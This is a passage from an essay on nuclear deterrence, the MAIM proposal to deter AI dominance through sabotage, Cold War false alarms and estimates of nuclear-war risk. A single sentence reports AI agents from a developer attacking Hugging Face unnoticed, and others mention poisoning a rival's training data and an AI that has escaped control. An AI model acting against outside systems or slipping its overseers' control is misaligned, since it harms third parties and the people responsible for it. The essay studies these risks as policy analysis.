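| Very nervous | 15 | 0.1 |
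| Nervous | 30 | 0.3 |
| Calm | 35 | 0.6 |

A calm leader first counts only the 20 aggressive leaders and puts the chance of an attack at 0.2. But a very nervous opponent would make the same estimate and strike, which raises the chance to 0.35. At that level a nervous opponent would strike too, which raises it to 0.65. The calm leader's threshold is 0.6, so he strikes. A calm opponent would reason the same way, and the two would fight a war that neither wanted. Schelling called this spiral the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

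If secure retaliation raised the threshold of every leader except the aggressive ones to 0.95, the reasoning would stop at 0.2 and both leaders would wait. Hidden weapons therefore give a leader less reason to strike and less reason to fear that his opponent will. The numbers are invented, and real leaders don't reason so neatly, but an alert or a troop movement in a crisis can raise each side's estimate in much the same way.

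### Why no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that nuclear weapons deter war. Governments used to start wars in the hope of winning with few losses, he argued, and nuclear weapons removed this hope. No attacker could be sure of destroying every enemy warhead, and a few surviving warheads could do more harm than any victory was worth. Waltz thought the world might be safer if nuclear weapons spread slowly to more states.

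The record partly supports Waltz. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for more than forty years and never fought a major war against each other. But Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. These wars stayed limited, as Waltz would have expected. They also illustrate what strategists call the stability-instability paradox, in which states that are confident that nobody will start a nuclear war become more willing to fight small conventional wars.

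Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain why nuclear powers spared enemies that had no nuclear weapons. The United States lost a war in Vietnam without using them. Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral prohibition had developed, and that leaders came to see nuclear weapons as something a civilised country does not use. In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about this taboo and agreed that they had to destroy it, which is good evidence that they felt it. But American leaders also had other reasons not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They worried about how the Soviet Union and China would respond, and the jungle offered few good targets for a nuclear bomb.

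Benoît Pelopidas argued in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that officials and scholars overestimate how well leaders controlled past crises. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American navy forced Soviet submarines to the surface without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes. Deterrence can't explain the Americans' good fortune, because they couldn't be deterred by weapons they didn't know about. A defender of Waltz could reply that fear made both governments more careful, so they needed less luck. Historians can't rerun the crisis to measure how much caution and luck each contributed.

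If deterrence kept the peace between nuclear powers, AI powers might be able to copy it, provided they can meet the same conditions. A taboo would be harder to copy, because the nuclear one grew after people had seen Hiroshima. If the peace was mostly luck, it gives no reason to expect that the next dangerous rivalry will turn out as well.

### Whether AI could find the hidden weapons

AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises the possibility of a "transparent ocean" in which AI reveals the position of missile submarines, and of AI that tracks missiles on mobile launchers. Submarines are hard to find because light and radio waves don't travel far through seawater, so searchers listen for them. According to the Modern War Institute, a sufficiently advanced AI might combine much fainter signs, such as tiny changes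 in water temperature and a submarine's wake. Chinese analysts have discussed using groups of underwater drones to follow American missile submarines through narrow waters.

The Cold War provides some evidence for both sides. The United States tracked many Soviet submarines with microphones on the sea floor. The Soviet Union learned of this, partly from a spy in the American navy, and built quieter submarines. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that this contest will continue, but faster, because AI would also help those who hide. Underwater drones could imitate a submarine's signature, and an AI could insert false images into a satellite's data. Both armies in Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys that look like real equipment to radar and heat sensors. The essay's claims about AI are still forecasts, and outsiders can't check whether those who hide or those who search are ahead,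 because navies keep what they know about finding submarines secret.

To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of a state's nuclear weapons at once. Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance of sinking all ten is only about 35 per cent (0.9^10). Even at 99 per cent each, there is almost a one in ten chance that at least one submarine survives, with dozens of warheads on board. But this calculation assumes that the chance of sinking each submarine is independent of the others, and a breakthrough in sensors might reveal all of them together. The calculation is also much less reassuring for Britain and France, which each rely on having at least one submarine at sea.

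In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Governments can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, which protects them from most cyberattacks. More exotic methods, such as tiny drones that jam the launch mechanisms, would probably miss some weapons and could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

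A government could react dangerously to this threat even if the threat never became real. If a leader expected a loss of 95 from striking first, and then came to believe that AI had reduced it to 70, his threshold for striking first would fall from 0.95 to 0.7. The opposing government, fearing for its weapons, might automate more of the launch decision so that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. On the other hand, a leader who suspects that half the submarines on his screen are decoys has a good reason not to attack.

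### The proposal to deter a bid for AI dominance

In a paper published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could escape from MAD and dominate everyone else. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could gain such an advantage, and that because every government knows this, none could expect to win a race. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

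Under MAIM, each state watches its rivals' chips, data centres and scientists, mostly by spying. It looks above all for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds a better one. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this is the most likely way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one.

If spies find such a project, the rival state can respond with increasing violence. It might begin with covert sabotage, for example by getting an insider to tamper with the training data so that the finished model performs badly. It could then openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply. If that failed, it could hit the data centre with missiles, and then threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with sabotage gives the other side a chance to stop before anyone dies. The proposal also calls for data centres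 in remote areas, where a strike would kill few people.

States have previously sabotaged technologies they feared. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But North Korea built its weapons anyway, and none of these countries could have destroyed the United States in return, whereas China and Russia could.

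In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that MAIM works differently from MAD. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds. Each side under MAD hides its weapons and leaves its cities exposed, but MAIM requires each side to leave its AI projects exposed, so a government that puts a data centre under a mountain looks as though it is preparing to cheat. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think it unhelpful to test MAIM against the usual conditions for MAD. They are right about secure second-strike forces, which MAIM doesn't need. But both kinds of deterrence still require that rivals can detect the forbidden act, and that the side considering it believes the threat and would lose more by acting than by stopping.

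### Seeing what a rival has built

In 1949, American and British aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test, and even then some senior officials in Washington didn't want to believe the result. The Modern War Institute essay points out that nothing like those filters will reveal the first superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a missile launch is a single unmistakable event, while AI improves a little at a time. A developer can add chips and automate more of its research in small steps, none of which looks serious enough to justify an attack.

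Kluth writes that AI agents are building the next generation of models by themselves. A foreign government that took this literally would conclude that a rival had already crossed the line. The companies describe a more gradual process, in which AI does much of the work and people still direct it, so a government would have to decide at what point in that process to start bombing.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival's AI progress. The United States might see China buying advanced chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack a harmless project. Or it might count chips and data centres and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less hardware than its American competitors, and senior American officials said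 they were surprised. Arnold adds that spies who can see a rival's progress can probably steal its work too, so the rival has good reason to keep them out.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has yet tested the threshold. They are right that vagueness about the *response* can deter. But everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, whereas a rival might not know that an intelligence recursion had begun. Even OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would usually see less than the developer does.

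They also expect states to demand inspections, using the threat of sabotage as leverage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, calls this circular. A state can't threaten to punish what it can't see, and it would need inspections to see it. Spies already provide some information, which could be enough to begin negotiations. But until inspections start, governments would be basing their threats on the poor information that worries Arnold.

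Another critic, David Abecassis, suggested that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. If Abecassis is right, states would have to draw the line much earlier, when the case for sabotage would be weaker.

### Whether sabotage would stop anything

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if an act succeeds, from deterrence by denial, which persuades the other side that the act will fail. MAIM relies first on denial, which requires very effective sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. An AI developer saves copies of a model during training, so it can return to the last good copy after an attack. In the exercises that MIRI's analyst has seen, players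 representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it.

Destroying a country's computing hardware might gain an attacker less time than expected. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and its suppliers deliver another 100 each year. If an attack destroys 90 units, the country will have 110 a year later, more than before the attack. An attacker could gain more time by hitting the factories that make the chips, but most of the advanced factories are in Taiwan, and an attack there would be an act of war against a third party.

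Hendrycks and Khoja stress how exposed AI development still is. The data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, and only a few suppliers make the essential equipment. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal adds that stealing a rival's model is also a kind of maiming attack, because it closes the gap between the two countries. This is a good point about the proposal's aim of preventing a monopoly, but theft does nothing about loss of control, since both countries would then have a copy of a dangerous system.

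*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies a supporter of MAIM might favour. But a data centre that Chinese intelligence can break into is also easier for criminals and terrorists to steal from, and they would not be interested in preserving a balance of power.

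The threat of missiles is hard to believe for the reason that troubled Kissinger. The 2018 American nuclear policy review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders would have to risk that to stop a project whose importance they might be unsure of, and Wildeford and Delaney suspect those leaders would rather risk American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a suggestion by Baum and colleagues that reverses MAIM. They thought rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its AI infrastructure. The nuclear record can't settle which threat is better, since it contains both successful threats to retaliate and attacks on unfinished weapons programmes.

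### A prize worth gambling for

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, raised what may be the most damaging objection to MAIM. They argue that a state loses its AI project whether it stops in response to a threat or carries on and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on.

A small chance of nuclear retaliation deters an attack because the punishment is so large, but the prize of superintelligence may look so large that even a small chance of winning it justifies an attempt. Suppose that winning the race would leave a state 1,000 units better off than stopping, and that failing would leave it 50 units worse off. The race is then worth trying to win if the chance of success is above about 5 per cent (50/1,050). To deter the attempt, the other side would have to make failure much worse by threatening cities or armies as well as data centres, which MIRI warns would greatly increase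 the danger of uncontrolled escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They don't believe a government would carry on once it expected such a strong response. That seems reasonable if leaders fear war more than they want dominance, but it is less reassuring if they think the other side is about to dominate them.

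A government that expects sabotage may also decide to strike first. Arnold describes the reasoning: the other side will attack if it thinks we are close to superintelligence, we lose if it attacks, so we must attack first. This is the same spiral that ruined the two calm leaders, with sabotage in place of missiles. A secure second-strike capability doesn't stop this spiral, because destroying a rival's data centre afterwards doesn't restore one's own.

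Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if no one had written about deterrence. This is fair, and agreed steps of escalation would probably be safer than improvised ones. But states following MAIM would also develop better means of sabotage, and the security dilemma implies that a rival that sees those preparations has a reason to hurry.

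A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects deterrence altogether. It describes a "suicide region" in which states race even when they know that everyone may die, because the risk is shared and only the winner gets the prize. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a state values winning at 100, losing at −100 and a catastrophe at −1,000, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent whether one state races or both. If the rival is already racing, staying out is worth −370 on average (0.3 × −1,000 + 0.7 × −100). Joining is worth −300 if the state has an even chance of winning when no catastrophe occurs. The catastrophe lowers both averages by the same 300, so its severity doesn't affect the choice.

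That result depends on two assumptions. If a second competitor raises the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 40 per cent, a state that joins the race loses 400 on average and does better to stay out. If the rival is not racing, a state that races alone loses 230 on average (0.3 × 1,000 − 0.7 × 100), while one that stays out loses nothing. With these numbers, each state races only because it expects the other to, and both would stop if they had good evidence that the other had stopped. A more valuable prize or a smaller danger would change this, and a government that put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent would expect to gain by racing alone.

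A rough balance between the competitors doesn't guarantee safety either. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which a technology race was particularly dangerous when the competitors were closely matched. Sabotage that kept the United States and China level could prolong that kind of race, unless both also agreed to slow down.

### How likely such a balance is

Delaney has tried to estimate the probability of MAIM, assuming that the United States leads and China has to respond. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he puts the chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI development by at least six months at 60 per cent. If that happened, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three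 is therefore about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6).

The figures are one researcher's judgements, and small changes in them can change their product a lot. If each is ten points too high, the product falls to 15 per cent. The cases where the second condition holds and the third fails matter more. In these, China has attacked American data centres and the United States has not backed down. On Delaney's odds, that happens about 17 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). A strategy meant to prevent an AI catastrophe could therefore cause a nuclear war, though he doesn't say how often such an attack would lead to one.

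Deterrence also works against only some of the dangers that AI might pose. A government can threaten the people building a system, and that might stop a reckless project before it gets out of control. But it can't deter a system that has already escaped and has no cities to lose, and it can hardly deter a terrorist who wants to die. Kluth similarly writes that AI models don't share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe, which every Cold War strategist relied on.

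Other researchers have looked for stability in different features of the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the systems AI depends on more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking them. This resembles hiding missiles in submarines more closely than MAIM does, but it would also protect a reckless project from anyone who wanted to stop it.

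MIRI would keep the threat of attack but apply it at an earlier stage of AI development. It suggests that states monitor advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which are much easier to see than a model's abilities. An attack at that stage would also come years before a rival could use superintelligence to defend itself. However, governments would have to forbid work long before anyone could show that it was dangerous, and give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

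## Accidents, false alarms and the chance of nuclear war

A threat of retaliation can discourage a leader from choosing war, but it does little to prevent a war that starts by mistake. An officer who wrongly believes the enemy has attacked may think he is retaliating. Such a war would still come from human relations, even if nobody wanted it.

### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left port for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The crews suffered extreme heat and their equipment repeatedly broke down, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents. On the night of 27 October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting one of the submarines, B-59, when it had to surface to charge its batteries.

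The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade. Arkhipov described the scene publicly once, in a talk that the National Security Archive (2022) published in English. He said that planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the tower, blinded the men with searchlights and fired more than 300 cannon shells past the submarine.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway and kept him from getting below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

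Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, remembered it differently. In his account, translated from Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky lost his temper while the submarine was still underwater and declared, "We will die but we will sink them all". He then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

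Neither Ketov nor Orlov was on the tower. Arkhipov was, but he avoided saying whether Savitsky had meant to use the nuclear torpedo, and Savitsky had died by the time the story came out. Several of the crew agree that Savitsky called for the torpedo, so he probably did, but what stopped him is less certain. No one knows how President Kennedy would have responded to a nuclear attack on American ships.

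### Computers that reported an attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack. The same data appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber force. Ten fighters and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off, though the president was not on board.

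On November 9, 1979, software that simulated an attack somehow passed from a computer test into NORAD's live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the fault, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Newspapers reported instead that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. Its officers suspected almost from the start that the warning was false and were confident of it within eight minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

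In March 1980 NORAD's commander told the Air Force that strict new safeguards would prevent a repeat. Three more false alerts followed in May and June. On 3 June a computer replaced some of the zeros in a routine message with twos, so commanders read that 2 and then 200 submarine missiles were on their way. Bomber crews started their engines, but this time no fighters took off. Engineers blamed a 46-cent chip, although they couldn't get it to fail again in tests.

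During one of these alarms, an aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected nothing. Brzezinski gave this account to Robert Gates, who later became secretary of defence. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980, so it is unclear which false alarm prompted it.

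Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. The computer rated it as highly reliable, which made him suspicious because he didn't think such a high rating was possible in those conditions. Radar had not confirmed the launches, and he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that he was right at 50/50. Reflected sunlight had triggered the satellite warning.

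Chatham House, a British policy institute, stresses that much depended on who was on duty. Petrov was covering for a sick colleague, had trained as an engineer, and had spent weeks fixing faults in the main computer. The popular story that he prevented a nuclear war is probably exaggerated, because several levels of command above him would also have had to believe the warning. Chatham House adds that Soviet forces are thought to have planned to launch only once they were under attack. Still, Petrov removed one step on the way to a launch, and he could not know what his superiors would do.

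People don't always judge so well. Twenty-five days earlier, Soviet ground controllers had mistaken a Korean airliner for an American spy plane. The pilot following it reported flashing lights. The controllers could have realized from this that it was a civilian aircraft, but they ordered him to fire, and all 269 people on board died.

### The Norwegian rocket and the dispute over close calls

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. They had notified more than 30 countries, including Russia, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar operators. The rocket's path resembled that of a missile launched from an American submarine, and Russian planners feared that one such missile might explode high overhead and blind their radars before a larger attack. Within minutes, operators saw that the rocket was not heading for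 Russia.

After a rocket launch set off an alarm in Russia, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. A former CIA official called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". But in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), the Russian nuclear specialist Pavel Podvig said the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin that day, and someone may have staged the briefcase scene the next day. Podvig rated the danger at 3 out of 10. He said the Russian system does not respond to a single missile and normally waits for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. Yeltsin also had a reason to exaggerate, because the war in Chechnya was making Russia look weak.

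Podvig's explanation is more convincing than the alarming ones, because it fits what specialists know about Russian procedure. The rocket also flew at a calm time, which matters because an alarm is less likely to be real when an attack is unlikely. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack but gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days. If the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, only about 1 per cent of alarms are real. If a crisis raises that chance to 1 in 1,000, an alarm is as likely to be real as false. A false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds is therefore much more dangerous when two governments expect war.

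Any estimate of the overall risk depends heavily on how close these incidents came to nuclear war. If each of the four had a 1 in 20 chance of ending in one, the chance that at least one would do so was about 19 per cent (1 − 0.95^4). If each had a 1 in 200 chance, it was about 2 per cent. There were also many smaller alarms. Five weeks before the NORAD incident of 1979, Odom told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that a radar had wrongly reported a missile heading for the sea off Oregon. A State Department adviser complained that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials had grown complacent about them.

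### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows so quickly from the last that nobody has time to intervene. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely brings down the others. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, because each device adds another part that can interact with the rest.

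Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seemed to be safer than Perrow expected. They found that these organisations put safety first, had backups for people as well as machines, trained constantly, let junior staff act on what they saw, and learned from mistakes.

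The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He considered this a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the armed forces had money, discipline, an apparently excellent record and a very strong reason to avoid accidents. But he found many incidents that few outsiders had known about. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

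Sagan also found that backups could create new dangers. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber flying near the warning radar at Thule Air Base in Greenland. If commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. In 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, commanders could have lost the radar and its backup at once, which would have looked like the start of an attack.

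He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the evidence better. Organisations also learned less than they should have, partly because officials protected themselves. They blamed the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 on a cheap chip or the wrong tape, and so avoided asking whether they had designed the system badly.

A defender of high-reliability theory can read the same incidents as successes, since somebody caught every error in time. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the government's auditors at GAO, gives this view some support because it blamed the computer problems on poor management and unsuitable machines, which better managers might have avoided. But according to the theory, organisations with enough at stake will manage well, and it is hard to think of an organisation with more at stake than NORAD, which could not get money for a test computer.

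The chance of accidental nuclear war depends heavily on whether safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards each miss one false alarm in 100, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss the same alarm one time in a million (0.01^3). But if a crisis makes everyone expect an attack, all three may fail together. If that happened with even one alarm in 1,000, the risk would be about a thousand times higher. Sagan's evidence shows that people who treated safeguards as independent were too confident, though it doesn't show how often safeguards would fail together.

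### What 81 years without a nuclear war can show

A small annual risk becomes large over enough years. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* each year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1 per cent a year, the chance over the 81 years since 1945 is about 56 per cent (1 − 0.99^81).

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without war | Chance of war in the next 100 years |
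|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 3.6 per cent, the world would have had only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one for 81 years. By the usual 95 per cent standard, statisticians can therefore reject a constant yearly risk above 3.6 per cent, but not a lower one. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would have given a 92 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long, and a risk of 1 per cent would have given a 44 per cent chance, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one.

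The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. It starts by treating every possible risk, from zero to certainty, as equally likely, then updates on the record. After *n* years without the event, the estimated chance for the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). Here *n* is 81, which gives 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. Another common one, which gives more weight to very high and very low risks, leads to 0.5/(*n* + 1), or about 0.6 per cent. Neither figure is very reliable with so little data.

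The historical record may also mislead us because only survivors can study it. Imagine 1,000 worlds, each with a 3 per cent yearly risk of a nuclear war that leaves nobody to write history. After 81 years, about 85 would have avoided such a war, and historians in all 85 could conclude that nuclear weapons had kept the peace. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this kind of distortion an "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it, and some deny that any correction is needed.

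The distortion is probably small in the nuclear case. Most researchers expect a large nuclear war to leave many survivors, and a war with a few dozen weapons would leave most of humanity alive. The selection of observers can't explain why even that smaller war hasn't happened, so the 81 years without a nuclear war are evidence that the risk has not been enormous.

The risk also varied from year to year. To take invented figures, if ten years of crisis each carried a 5 per cent risk and the other 71 each carried 0.2 per cent, the average would be about 0.8 per cent a year. But the chance of war would be 40 per cent over the ten crisis years and only 13 per cent over the other 71. Someone predicting the risk over the next 50 years would therefore need to know how many of them will be like 1962, which can't be worked out from the average.

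### Published estimates of the risk

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, estimated the yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He looked only at wars that might grow out of another crisis like the one over Cuba, and he expected such a crisis about once in 50 years. He put the chance that it would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at between 10 and 50 per cent, and gave the same range for the chance that this use would lead to full-scale war. The yearly risk is therefore between 0.02 per cent (0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.5 per cent (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5). Other routes to war would add to it.

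In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimated how often warning systems give serious false alarms, how often the two countries are in crisis, and how likely leaders are to launch in response to a false alarm. They calculated the yearly chance of inadvertent nuclear war many times, using different values for each. Their central estimate was around 1 per cent, with a plausible range from a few hundredths of a per cent to about 7 per cent. The top of that range is hard to reconcile with 81 years without nuclear war. The weakest part of the model is the estimate of how likely leaders are to launch, because no leader has ever done so in response to a false alarm.

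Surveys instead ask people to estimate the risk directly. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among the experts, 1 per cent among the superforecasters and 10 per cent among a sample of the American public, or roughly 0.24, 0.05 and 0.5 per cent a year. A later article from the same survey, which the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* summarises, gives the same medians for the experts and superforecasters.

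Participants typically spent nine hours on the two questionnaires, but few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the most likely wars would begin. A good record at predicting elections or border clashes over a year or two may not make someone good at predicting an event that has never happened.

The respondents linked the danger mainly to relations between states. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. An accidental nuclear explosion would not change the median forecast, nor would a breakthrough that made missile submarines easier to find. Still, the median expert thought that the risk would fall by 20 per cent if every nuclear state reviewed its own safeguards against accidental use, and by 25 per cent if leaders had a secure network for talking in a crisis. The median expert gave each measure only a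 15 per cent chance of adoption.

Earlier surveys covered different events, so their figures are hard to compare. Williams and colleagues list a 2005 survey in which 79 security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20 per cent. No attack came, an outcome that their estimate made 80 per cent likely. In a 2022 survey, 12 experts gave a median chance of 8 per cent that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 88 superforecasters gave 4 per cent.

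### Toby Ord's comparison and the Doomsday Clock

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values. The first figure is his estimate of the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe, which is much lower than the chance of a nuclear war. People often miss this distinction and quote the figures as though he thought an AI catastrophe a hundred times as likely as a nuclear war.

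If the yearly risk stayed at the 0.24 per cent implied by the experts' answers, the chance of a war killing at least 10 million people would be a little over 20 per cent over a century. Ord's figure would then imply that only about one such war in 200 would end in an existential catastrophe. That is a reasonable guess if, as most researchers believe, humanity would survive even a severe nuclear winter.

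Ord's figure for AI rests on much less evidence than his figure for nuclear war. An even chance that people build AI more capable than themselves within the century, and a one in five chance that it then goes catastrophically wrong, would give 1 in 10. But people have no experience with such systems to compare with 81 years of nuclear weapons, and researchers can't yet calculate the damage as they can for a warhead. Ord describes his figures as rough. The gap between them mostly reflects his view that AI could permanently disempower humanity in a way that nuclear war probably could not, so a reader who rejects that view has no reason to accept the ratio of a hundred to one.

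The Doomsday Clock is better known than any of these estimates. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, has published it since 1947 to show how close its experts think humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 they set it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. As AI Frontiers notes, the clock stood at 12 minutes in the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis.

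The clock is a warning from a panel of informed people, not a measurement. No formula turns a probability into minutes, so 85 seconds does not mean the danger is eight times as great as it was at 12 minutes. Since 2007 the panel has also considered climate change and other technologies, so the clock can move without any change in the risk of nuclear war. The panel also set the clock at most once a year, so the time did not change during the thirteen days of the Cuban crisis, when the danger was probably at its greatest.

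### Whether people have managed the danger

A critic can accept all this and still find the record encouraging. Rival governments have kept thousands of nuclear weapons for decades without fighting a nuclear war, despite false alarms, faulty wiring and at least one captain who lost his temper. On this view, people can manage a danger that comes from human relations, even an enormous one.

This view has a good deal of truth in it. People did learn from some mistakes. NORAD got its separate test computer after the false alerts, and in 1980 its commanders did not send up fighters, though they had seven months earlier. Most of the alarms also had further safeguards behind them, which the more dramatic accounts leave out. If a single error could start a nuclear war, the world would probably not have lasted 81 years.

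But the reply holds only if the risk also stays low for as long as the weapons exist. To keep the chance of nuclear war in a century below 1 per cent, governments would have to hold the yearly risk to about 0.01 per cent. It would take roughly 30,000 years without a nuclear war to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is that low. Eighty-one years is far too short, so anyone who claims that the danger is under control has to rely on an argument about the safeguards themselves.

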